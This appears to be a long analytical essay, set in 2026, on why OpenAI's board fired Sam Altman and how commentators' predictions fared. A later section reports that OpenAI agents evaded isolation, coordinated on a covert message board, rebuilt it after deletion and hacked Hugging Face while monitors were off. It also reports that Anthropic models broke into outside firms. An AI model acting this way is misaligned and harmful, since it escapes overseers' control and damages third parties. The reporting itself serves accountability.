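Taylor and Summers hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, and OpenAI announced the results the following March. The lawyers had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. They found that the board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about "product safety or security", the "pace of development", the company's finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners.

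WilmerHale's finding is the best evidence against the pace explanation, because its lawyers had questioned the directors and explicitly rejected that explanation. It is much weaker evidence against the oversight explanation. WilmerHale ruled out OpenAI's statements to investors, customers and business partners as a cause, but it did not rule out Altman's statements to the directors.

WilmerHale also concluded that the board's 17 November announcement had accurately described its decision and reasons. In that announcement, the board accused Altman of a lack of candour "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". The board's main responsibility was to ensure that OpenAI pursued its mission, and safety was central to that mission. So the lawyers accepted, in general terms, that the directors thought Altman's conduct was stopping them from doing their job.

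The lawyers found that the directors expected the firing to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. This counts against the critics who thought the board was willing to wreck OpenAI from the start. But the directors could still have hoped that a new chief executive would move more slowly.

The board had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale concluded that the board had "broad discretion" to fire him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". These conclusions do not establish that he told the truth. OpenAI did not list the allegations in its summary or say which ones the lawyers believed.

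Taylor was more reassuring when he spoke to reporters. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), he told them that the old board had acted in good faith and that the matter was "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman". "Simply" makes it sound like a falling-out between colleagues, but the board was supposed to be supervising Altman.

OpenAI published its own summary but no written report, though The New Yorker reported in 2026 that many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that new directors had received oral briefings on the details, but someone involved in the process disputed this. Outsiders therefore have only a summary from a committee that recommended keeping Altman on the day it was issued. The summary may well be accurate. Sutskever, whom the lawyers had interviewed, later testified that he had no reason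 to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, though he was too far removed from the inquiry to judge its integrity.

Taylor also announced that the board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. That board included Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman less than four months earlier. D'Angelo had either changed his mind about Altman or decided that OpenAI was now better off with him.

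The new directors also strengthened the company's conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created a committee to look after the mission. A clash of personalities alone would not have called for these measures, which are remedies for a board that isn't being told what it needs to know.

### Toner's account of May 2024

In December 2023, Helen Toner told The Wall Street Journal that the board had lost trust in Altman. She gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024, which was the fullest early explanation from a member of the old board.

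She said Altman had not told the directors beforehand about the release of ChatGPT, which they discovered on Twitter, and had not disclosed that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund. His ownership mattered because OpenAI's voting rules depended on which directors had a financial stake.

She also said that Altman had given the board "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company. Two executives, she said, had told the directors about what they called "psychological abuse" and had shown them screenshots and documents that the executives said showed Altman lying and manipulating people.

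The directors of a furniture company might fire a chief executive for hiding his ownership of a fund or abusing his managers, but they would have no equivalent of the complaint about safety processes. If Toner is right, the board couldn't tell how well OpenAI's few formal safeguards were working, because the person reporting on them was unreliable. She did not claim that a particular model was dangerous or that the directors wanted to delay one, so her account is compatible with WilmerHale's conclusion that such concerns did not cause the firing.

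Toner said this after six months under attack, and the oversight explanation is flattering to her because it makes the directors look principled without making them look like doomers. Her account needed support from documents written before the firing or from people with less to gain. Some of both appeared over the next two years.

### Sutskever's 52 pages

Sutskever had written such a document in 2023. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that it was 52 pages long and he prepared it at the board's request. Lawyers in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI questioned him about it in October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows some of its complaints.

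One section was headed "Pitting People Against Each Other". Sutskever wrote that Altman had set Murati against Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. He also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor refusing the conditions set by her brother Dario, who had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought Altman should have rejected them outright. Elsewhere he accused Altman of lying because Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

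These examples are about management and involve nothing specific to AGI. They fit the honesty explanation well. The episode with Pachocki also suggests a less noble motive, since Sutskever complained in the memo that Altman had undermined him personally. Altman had reportedly reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023. But Sutskever testified that by the time of the vote he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so the demotion can't have prompted the idea.

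Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who published a biography of Altman in 2025, had written in an article that Sutskever was waiting until the board's dynamics allowed Altman to be replaced. Sutskever confirmed this. He wanted a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and he got one when several directors left in quick succession. Hagey also reported that he had expected OpenAI's employees to cheer the firing, but Sutskever said he had thought they would not "feel strongly either way".

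Much of his evidence was second-hand. Murati had told him about the episode with Daniela Amodei, and he thought she had also given him the screenshots of messages between Altman and Brockman. He had written that Altman retaliated against Murati for her criticism, and had named a colleague who was present at the relevant meetings, but he never spoke to that colleague. Asked why he had not talked to any of the people he named, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." The memo also listed people the directors might want to interview, but he did not discuss with the rest of the board whether to follow this up. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

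This is embarrassing for the board, and it supports WilmerHale's criticism that the directors acted without a full inquiry. It matters less to the question of why they fired Altman, which depends on what they believed about him. They could have acted on a sincere belief without checking it properly.

Sutskever also described a proposal that most columnists knew little about in November 2023. A day, or possibly two, after the firing, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks were extremely brief because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

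People who still believe the firing was about safety could make more of the proposed merger with Anthropic. Directors who wanted only a more honest manager would not normally consider handing the company to a competitor, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI and built a company around AI safety. But Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first, and the board badly needed a leader. Anthropic was also racing to build powerful AI, so a merger would make more sense for directors who mainly wanted leaders they could trust with the technology than for directors who wanted to slow its development.

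At the trial the following May, Sutskever said that Altman's behavior was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted building safe AGI among such goals. He was treating safety as one of many things that suffer when executives can't trust each other. His criticism is easier to believe because he still owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so he had a great deal to lose by damaging the company's chief executive.

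He also said in the deposition that he resigned in 2024 because he had "a big new vision" that seemed better suited to a new company. That answer does not support columnists who counted his departure as a protest over safety.

### The New Yorker investigation

In April 2026 The New Yorker published a long investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based partly on internal documents. The magazine described about 70 pages of messages, documents and photographs that Sutskever and others had compiled for the board, more than the 52 pages he had mentioned under oath. According to those papers, Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and directors, particularly about safety. Tech Brew reported that the investigation also drew on more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while at OpenAI.

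Amodei had left years before the firing and now runs OpenAI's main rival. His notes can't show what the four directors were thinking in November 2023, but they suggest that complaints about Altman's honesty began before that autumn.

Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) includes the detail most relevant to motive. Some directors saw the documents as proof that Altman's job "entrusted him with the future of humanity" although "he could not be trusted". This is almost exactly the oversight explanation. These directors distrusted Altman, as a board might distrust any chief executive, and were alarmed because they also believed he was in charge of humanity's future.

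The magazine also argued that OpenAI had abandoned its original commitment to put safety first. That may be true, and it would have given the directors good reason to worry about pace. But they may have acted for other reasons, and much of the decline the magazine described came after the firing.

### The trial of 2026

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying the charity he helped found. The case came to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) noted that Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. His lawyers therefore had an interest in linking the firing to safety, while OpenAI's lawyers preferred that the jury see it as a quarrel among executives. Musk also owned a competing AI company.

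The former directors' testimony helped Musk less than it might have. Toner described "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause", as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). She said the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, and she did not testify that OpenAI was moving too fast. Sutskever had started the process by confiding his own worries to her.

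Tasha McCauley connected honesty to safety more explicitly. She joined the board in 2018, optimistic about a structure meant to resist investor pressure. But as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported, that structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed, and she testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". They were also unsure how much control they had over the for-profit company, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

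A director who says this is explaining why she could not tolerate a problem that another board might have accepted for years. She expects AI to become more dangerous, but she is not complaining about the speed of development. McCauley, like Toner, had a reputation to repair. But Shivon Zilis, who left the board before the firing, supported part of their story. According to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*, Zilis testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". She is hardly neutral either, since she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

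Murati gave the most useful testimony. She said that Altman was "creating chaos", telling one person one thing and "completely the opposite to another person", and that he had sometimes deceived her. She also described an incident involving safety, reported in Futurism's *Under Oath*, in which Altman falsely told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by OpenAI's internal safety board.

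Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had announced less than two weeks before the firing. He put it to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as a hypothetical in which a chief executive releases a model without a safety review and falsely tells people that it did not need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was not giving evidence about what had happened. But his answer explains why lies about a review matter even when no harm follows. The next model may be dangerous, and the directors will have no reason to believe what they hear about it.

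Even so, Murati wanted Altman to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She knew about the safety review incident first-hand but still preferred keeping him to letting the company collapse. The evidence gave the board a reason to act, but a well-informed person could reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

The jury also heard from Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI. She thought the company had become more interested in products than research, and that the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley lacked their safety experience. Her testimony helps show what OpenAI lost after November 2023, but she was not on the board and could not explain its vote.

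Altman told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Molo reminded him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he had lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it, according to The Mendocino Voice. Molo also challenged Altman's 2023 statement to the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI, because Altman had not disclosed an indirect interest.

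On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult, because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer.

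The verdict did not settle whether Altman lied. The jurors answered only the questions about timing and never reached Musk's allegations, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Even a victory for Musk would not have established why the board fired Altman, since his case was about what OpenAI owed to a charity and its donors, and the firing came up only as evidence about Altman's character.

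### Which explanation fits

| Evidence | Pace of AI | Honesty alone | Honesty, because safety oversight depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcap's and Shear's denials, November 2023 | Weakly against | Fits | Fits |
| Reports about Q*, November 2023 | Fits, but later testimony undercuts them | Does not fit | Fits poorly |
| Complaints about Altman's treatment of staff, December 2023 | No support | Fits | Fits if fear kept staff from reporting problems |
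| WilmerHale's findings, March 2024 | Strongly against | Fits | Fits if "product safety" means the safety of particular products |
| Toner's examples, May 2024 | Little support | Fits most of them | Fits all of them |
| Sutskever's examples of bad management | No support | Fits | Little support |
| Talks with Anthropic after the firing | Some support | Hard to explain | Fits |
| Murati's testimony about the skipped safety review | Little support | Fits | Strong support |
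| McCauley's testimony about rising stakes | Some support | Explains only part of it | Strong support |

The evidence gives little support to the explanation that the directors fired Altman over the pace of AI development. Directors who wanted to slow OpenAI down would have had some reason to tell Murati or Shear to delay a product, and Shear took the job on the understanding that the company would keep selling its models. The directors plainly worried about where AI was heading, but no director has testified that a disagreement over speed decided the vote.

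Choosing between the other two is harder because both predict that the directors would accuse Altman of lying, and they differ only on which lies should have mattered most. Toner mentioned safety processes alongside a venture fund and the treatment of executives, and most of the complaints that lawyers read to Sutskever could have come from any badly run company. But the accusations about safety came from several people and concerned separate events. They included the skipped review that Murati described and the Bing test in India, which Altman had reportedly not mentioned to the board.

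The four board members who voted to fire Altman may have had different reasons. The oversight explanation fits Toner and McCauley best. Sutskever was more worried about superintelligence than almost anyone, but he seems to have been driven mainly by years of dealing with Altman as a colleague. Many columnists, however, treated him as the frightened scientist at the centre of the story. D'Angelo's reasons are the least clear, and his support for Altman in March 2024 suggests that he never thought the danger was overwhelming.

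It is equally misleading to say simply that the firing was about safety or that it had nothing to do with safety. Taylor was right that the directors had lost trust in Altman, but most of them had only that trust to rely on for safety. They were part-time outsiders who did not test models or attend product meetings, and they could stop something dangerous only if somebody told them about it.

### The November columns and their motives

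Many early columns need correcting. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson guessed that the rush to build and sell stronger models had troubled some directors, but that now looks unlikely. Roose was right about who gained power in November, but the fight did not begin as a contest between people who saw AI as a tool and people who saw it as a monster. Altman might have lost this board's confidence whatever he believed about AI.

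Vinod Khosla and The Daily Beast have more to retract, because their accusation that the directors sacrificed a great company to a quasi-religious fear depends on the pace explanation. Andrew Stuttaford looked for the board's motive in the last paragraph of its announcement, but the earlier complaint about candour was a better guide. He and the others can still call the board incompetent, and Sutskever's deposition gives them new evidence for that. But incompetence doesn't show that the directors acted out of fear of AI, since people without that fear also fire chief executives clumsily.

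Ann Skeet's defence of the board has become stronger because the testimony provides some evidence that Altman was failing the mission, which her argument needed. However, a careful board would have checked that evidence before acting.

Of the columnists, Klein changed his view most clearly, and he did so early, on a podcast that many readers of his column probably never heard. Roose was still calling the firing "an attempted coup" in June 2024. Gary Marcus changed his view less than Klein did. In November 2023 he told the New Statesman that the board seemed alarmed by Altman's urge to expand. By the following spring he was stressing Altman's lack of candour. When the New Yorker investigation came out, he wrote in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* that it vindicated concerns he had been the first to raise. He thought Farrow and Marantz had made the case much more strongly than he had.

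By then the argument had shifted from what the board feared to whether Altman could be trusted. That question is easier to answer than the one columnists argued about in Thanksgiving week, and readers can care about it without having an opinion about superintelligence. Sarah Kreps, who had warned in 2023 that the turmoil would speed up the AI race, told the Associated Press during the trial that it was "not looking good for any of them", when public opinion of AI was already poor.

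Klein's argument that nobody could stop an AI company still holds after his change of mind, because he had never claimed to know why the board acted. But the later evidence shows that the directors were trying to replace a chief executive they did not trust and had no emergency to show anyone, so November 2023 did not test whether a board could stop a company in an emergency. If a board had proof that a model was about to do serious harm, more of the staff might take its side. The board would also need the chief executive, or somebody close to him, to be willing to bring it that proof.

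## The columns' claims against later events

Many of the claims columnists made about OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 were predictions, though they rarely came with dates or odds. Enough has happened since to judge most of them. In the table, "overtaken" means that events have gone against a claim, even if it was reasonable when the columnist made it.

| Claim | Made by | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
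| Capital now governs AI | Roose, Warzel, Pistor | Borne out at OpenAI, except that the charity kept a veto |
| Microsoft would call the shots at OpenAI | Pistor | Overtaken |
| OpenAI was not preparing properly for stronger systems | Leike, Salib | Borne out |
| Nobody could stop an AI company | Klein | Undecided |
| The AI safety movement was dead | Cowen | Overtaken |
| AGI was remote | Malik, New York magazine's columnist | Overtaken |
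| Extinction by AI was a fantasy | Dunn, the Mercatus Center | Undecided |

### Who owns OpenAI and who controls it

Investors got much of what they wanted when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The deal removed the cap on returns and, as Fortune (2025) reported, lifted long-standing limits on raising capital. By OpenAI's account, it left employees and investors other than Microsoft with 47 percent of the company. The following February, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026): $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. The investment valued the company at $730 billion before the new money. By June OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, though according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026) it had not decided when to go ahead.

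The Foundation became rich too. It owns 26 percent of OpenAI and will receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that gives the value of the stake at the end of 2025. The Foundation had started that year with about $14 million on hand. Nearly all of its wealth depends on OpenAI's success, so directors who held the company back for humanity's sake might also make the charity poorer.

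The Foundation kept more legal power than Roose expected. He had thought that cautious people might return to the board but would have no veto. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set the terms on which the state agreed not to oppose the restructuring. Under those terms, only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission or sell itself. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

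The committee has used its power at least a little. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, called this encouraging. But it found no public evidence that the committee, made up of part-time directors, has its own staff.

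The *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review, reports that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. California and Delaware had given OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only the Foundation, and it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline.

Roose correctly predicted that money would drive OpenAI, but he was wrong that cautious people would have no veto. It is unclear how strong that veto is. The committee's two known requests were for delays, and there is no public evidence that it has blocked a product investors badly wanted.

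Pistor's prediction that Microsoft would be "calling the shots" now looks wrong. The 2025 deal ended Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a further revision in spring 2026, which let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider and removed a clause that could have cut off Microsoft's rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. In 2023, the directors' right to decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI was one of their few real powers over Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Pistor's broader argument about capital still holds, because OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft by finding other rich backers.

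### OpenAI and its own agents

Just over a year after agreeing not to oppose the restructuring, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He named the Foundation as a defendant along with the company it was supposed to oversee. The suit, filed on 16 November 2026, centres on an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (An agent is a system that carries out tasks with little human direction.)

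According to Not For Private Gain, the trouble began two months earlier. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board since 12 May. An OpenAI team noticed this but did not understand its significance. On 27 June staff linked some suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking skills, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI accidentally wiped the message board while repairing the server, and three days later the agents found another way to communicate.

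About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, taking more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible.

OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it acknowledged that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported in October that OpenAI's system for watching its internal agents had gaps. According to Xinhua, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

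*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Bonta blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Leike had made almost the same complaint about "shiny products" two and a half years earlier.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI also announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a programme that lets METR and three other outside organizations examine its safeguards from inside the company.

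Leike warned that OpenAI was not preparing properly for what it planned to build. Two years later, the company lost control of systems it was testing, after its own staff had seen several signs of trouble. That is enough to say his warning was borne out, even though the court has yet to decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

Later events support Salib's argument less well. He thought that closing the superalignment team showed OpenAI had stopped taking safety seriously. But the team worked on superhuman AI, and the failures in July were more basic. OpenAI did not isolate its agents properly, run the monitors it had or act on early signs of trouble. The team might have helped with some of these failures, but nobody can know.

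The problem was also not unique to OpenAI. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) recounts that Anthropic, which Leike had joined, reviewed its records after the Hugging Face attack and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing. In one case they stole data, and in another they planted malware. A contractor had accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet. A shared problem is hardly more reassuring, but it makes it harder to attribute the July attack entirely to OpenAI's culture.

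The other state lawsuits against OpenAI are mostly about harm to ordinary users. Florida brought the first in June 2026. Boone reports that at least eight states allege that the company's chatbot has hurt children, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged paranoia. These cases are closer to Steven Adler's worries about chatbots than to anything the 2023 columnists wrote about superintelligence.

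### Whether anyone can stop an AI company

Klein thought nobody could stop an AI company. The closest thing to a test of this view came in spring 2026, when Anthropic had a new model, Mythos, that was exceptionally good at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wanted to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, and the White House asked it not to.

Transformer pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. The government's leverage was that it could make an already bad relationship worse. Dean Ball, who had defended the closure of the superalignment team, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

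OpenAI also suspended some of its own training and testing that summer because its next model, Astra, was approaching what the company considers a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In September, Altman told the UN Security Council that the company would slow down, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026).

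These episodes show that governments can pressure AI companies and that companies can pause for a few weeks. Klein worried that a company might refuse to stop when regulators told it to, or might move to a friendlier country. Neither has happened, so his claim remains undecided.

The agents' behavior in July 2026 made his opening story, about an AI that its engineers can't shut down, less far-fetched, because OpenAI's agents rebuilt their means of communication after the company had unknowingly destroyed it. But the intrusion at Hugging Face ended after about two and a half days, and OpenAI could still pause its tests once it understood what was happening, though that was much too late to help Hugging Face.

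### Cowen's dead movement

In early 2025 Cowen looked like a good forecaster. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047, the bill Cowen had complained about. On the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had told companies to test their models for safety and share the results with the government. In February Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris. That June the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

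Mythos changed the administration's tone. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that by early May 2026 the White House was discussing a formal government review of powerful models before release, which was close to the policy Trump had scrapped. Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI said they would give the government early access to their models.

Some of the movement's ideas also became law. In 2025 California passed SB 53, a milder successor to the vetoed bill. Companies can face penalties if they fail to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked Newsom to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

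Members of Congress from both parties proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would license outside experts to check whether companies' safety plans keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Freedman and Hadfield argued for it by comparing AI companies with Boeing, which cannot decide alone whether its planes are ready to fly. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

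The midterm elections of November 2026 were another bad sign for Cowen's claim. Democrats won both houses of Congress after a campaign in which candidates of both parties talked about AI. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis published after the vote, found that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well and the industry's had done poorly. It also found that AI had probably decided few races, so the result doesn't prove that voters had come to fear extinction.

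Few people would now call the movement dead, though its opponents remain active. In spring 2026, Trump officials were still pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety bills.

Cowen mistook the AI safety movement's low point for its end, but his argument that people learn about a technology's dangers by using it holds up better. The Trump administration changed its mind in roughly this way, after years of unpersuasive warnings, because of a model that could break into computers.

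### AGI and extinction

Malik suggested that AGI might not arrive even in our grandchildren's lifetimes, and the New York magazine columnist saw no reason to expect it soon.

By spring 2026 an amateur mathematician had solved a 60-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős with a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro, and experts believed the new method might have broader applications. Transformer reported that Mythos solved nearly 30 percent of the problems that human experts had failed to solve in a set of biology questions. Agents could also work together for days and chain several attacks on well-defended computers, as OpenAI learned from a damaging experience.

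OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, according to Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). Christiano thought it could take from several months to several years.

It is no longer reasonable to call AGI a matter for our great-grandchildren. People can still argue about whether any of these systems is AGI, since OpenAI's definition covers most paid work, much of which is physical.

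Claims about whether AI could wipe out humanity are much harder to score. It hasn't happened, but most people who feared it in 2023 did not say it would happen by 2026. A better test is to check the reasons given for dismissing the danger, several of which have not held up.

The Mercatus Center expected people to see the danger coming and companies to stop a menacing AI at once. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff saw some of the danger coming but let the test continue. The New York columnist thought even a superintelligent program might stay obedient because it depended on people. The agents depended entirely on computers that people owned and ran, but still broke out of their test environment.

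Dunn mocked the fear of "self-aware super-intelligence", but the agents later caused trouble whether or not they were self-aware.

None of this means extinction is likely. Breaking into a company's servers is very far from killing everyone, and OpenAI and Hugging Face recovered. But people close to the technology take the danger seriously. In November 2026, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

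His estimate implies a 90 percent chance that 2027 will pass without a takeover, so a quiet year would not prove him wrong. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10 percent or zero should respond to such a year by lowering the probability of the 10 percent figure from 50 percent to about 47 percent. One uneventful year can't settle much, and neither could the three years since the firing.

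### Whether the doomers gained standing

Nobody appears to have published a poll that asked the public the same question about catastrophic risk just before and just after each of the two episodes. Such a poll would have been the fairest test of whether the episodes discredited people who fear AI. No study has isolated the effect of either one.

The closest evidence comes from the Pew Research Center, which has repeatedly asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned.

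| Survey dates | Adults surveyed | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July to 6 August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% |
| 12 to 18 August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% |
| 9 to 15 June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% |

Both episodes took place between Pew's August 2023 and August 2024 surveys, and the share of people worried about AI barely moved. It had been 38 percent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, so most of the increase came before the board fired Altman. But Pew asks about AI in daily life. Someone afraid of losing a job gives the same answer as someone afraid of extinction, so the number of doomers could have changed a lot without affecting the total.

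Later polls can't show whether the events of November 2023 changed people's minds. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. But by then they had also heard about rogue agents, lawsuits over children's safety and the fight over data centres, and many were worried about their jobs. If a pollster asked them now what had changed their minds, most would struggle to separate one cause from another.

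There is even less research on press coverage. In May 2024, the month the superalignment team's leaders resigned, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) argued in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* that coverage of AI focused mostly on existential risk and played down other risks. They were making a case against strict regulation, and the alarming op-eds and headlines they collected as examples can't show how common such articles were. To find out, someone would have to count how many articles in a representative sample of AI coverage mentioned extinction.

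Their chronology is still useful. They traced the turning point to February 2023, when Roose described his disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and the peak to June of that year, when Time magazine ran a cover reading "THE END OF HUMANITY". If they are right, fear of extinction was already a mainstream subject months before OpenAI's board acted. The firing gave columnists a new occasion to argue about doomers, who were already famous.

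David Sacks, the investor who served as Trump's AI czar, had used "doomer" as an insult, complaining of a "doomer industrial complex" that spread fear to win favourable regulation. In his Platformer column of early May 2026, Casey Newton reused the phrase, writing that the complex now included "a growing number of federal agencies and Trump administration officials". He added that these agencies and officials should have taken the fears seriously all along. Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, the company that made Mythos.

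On 9 September 2026 TechCrunch called Christiano a "doomer" in a news headline, which the Jordanian site Ammon News reposted as *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). That day Christiano wrote that there was now "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

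Two examples can't establish how most columnists use a word, and only Newton's comes from a column. But the appointment contrasts with the view Khosla and Stuttaford held in 2023, that people with fears like Christiano's should not run OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the company appointed him partly for public relations, during an uproar over its safety record. If so, OpenAI thought a doomer on the board would make it look more trustworthy.
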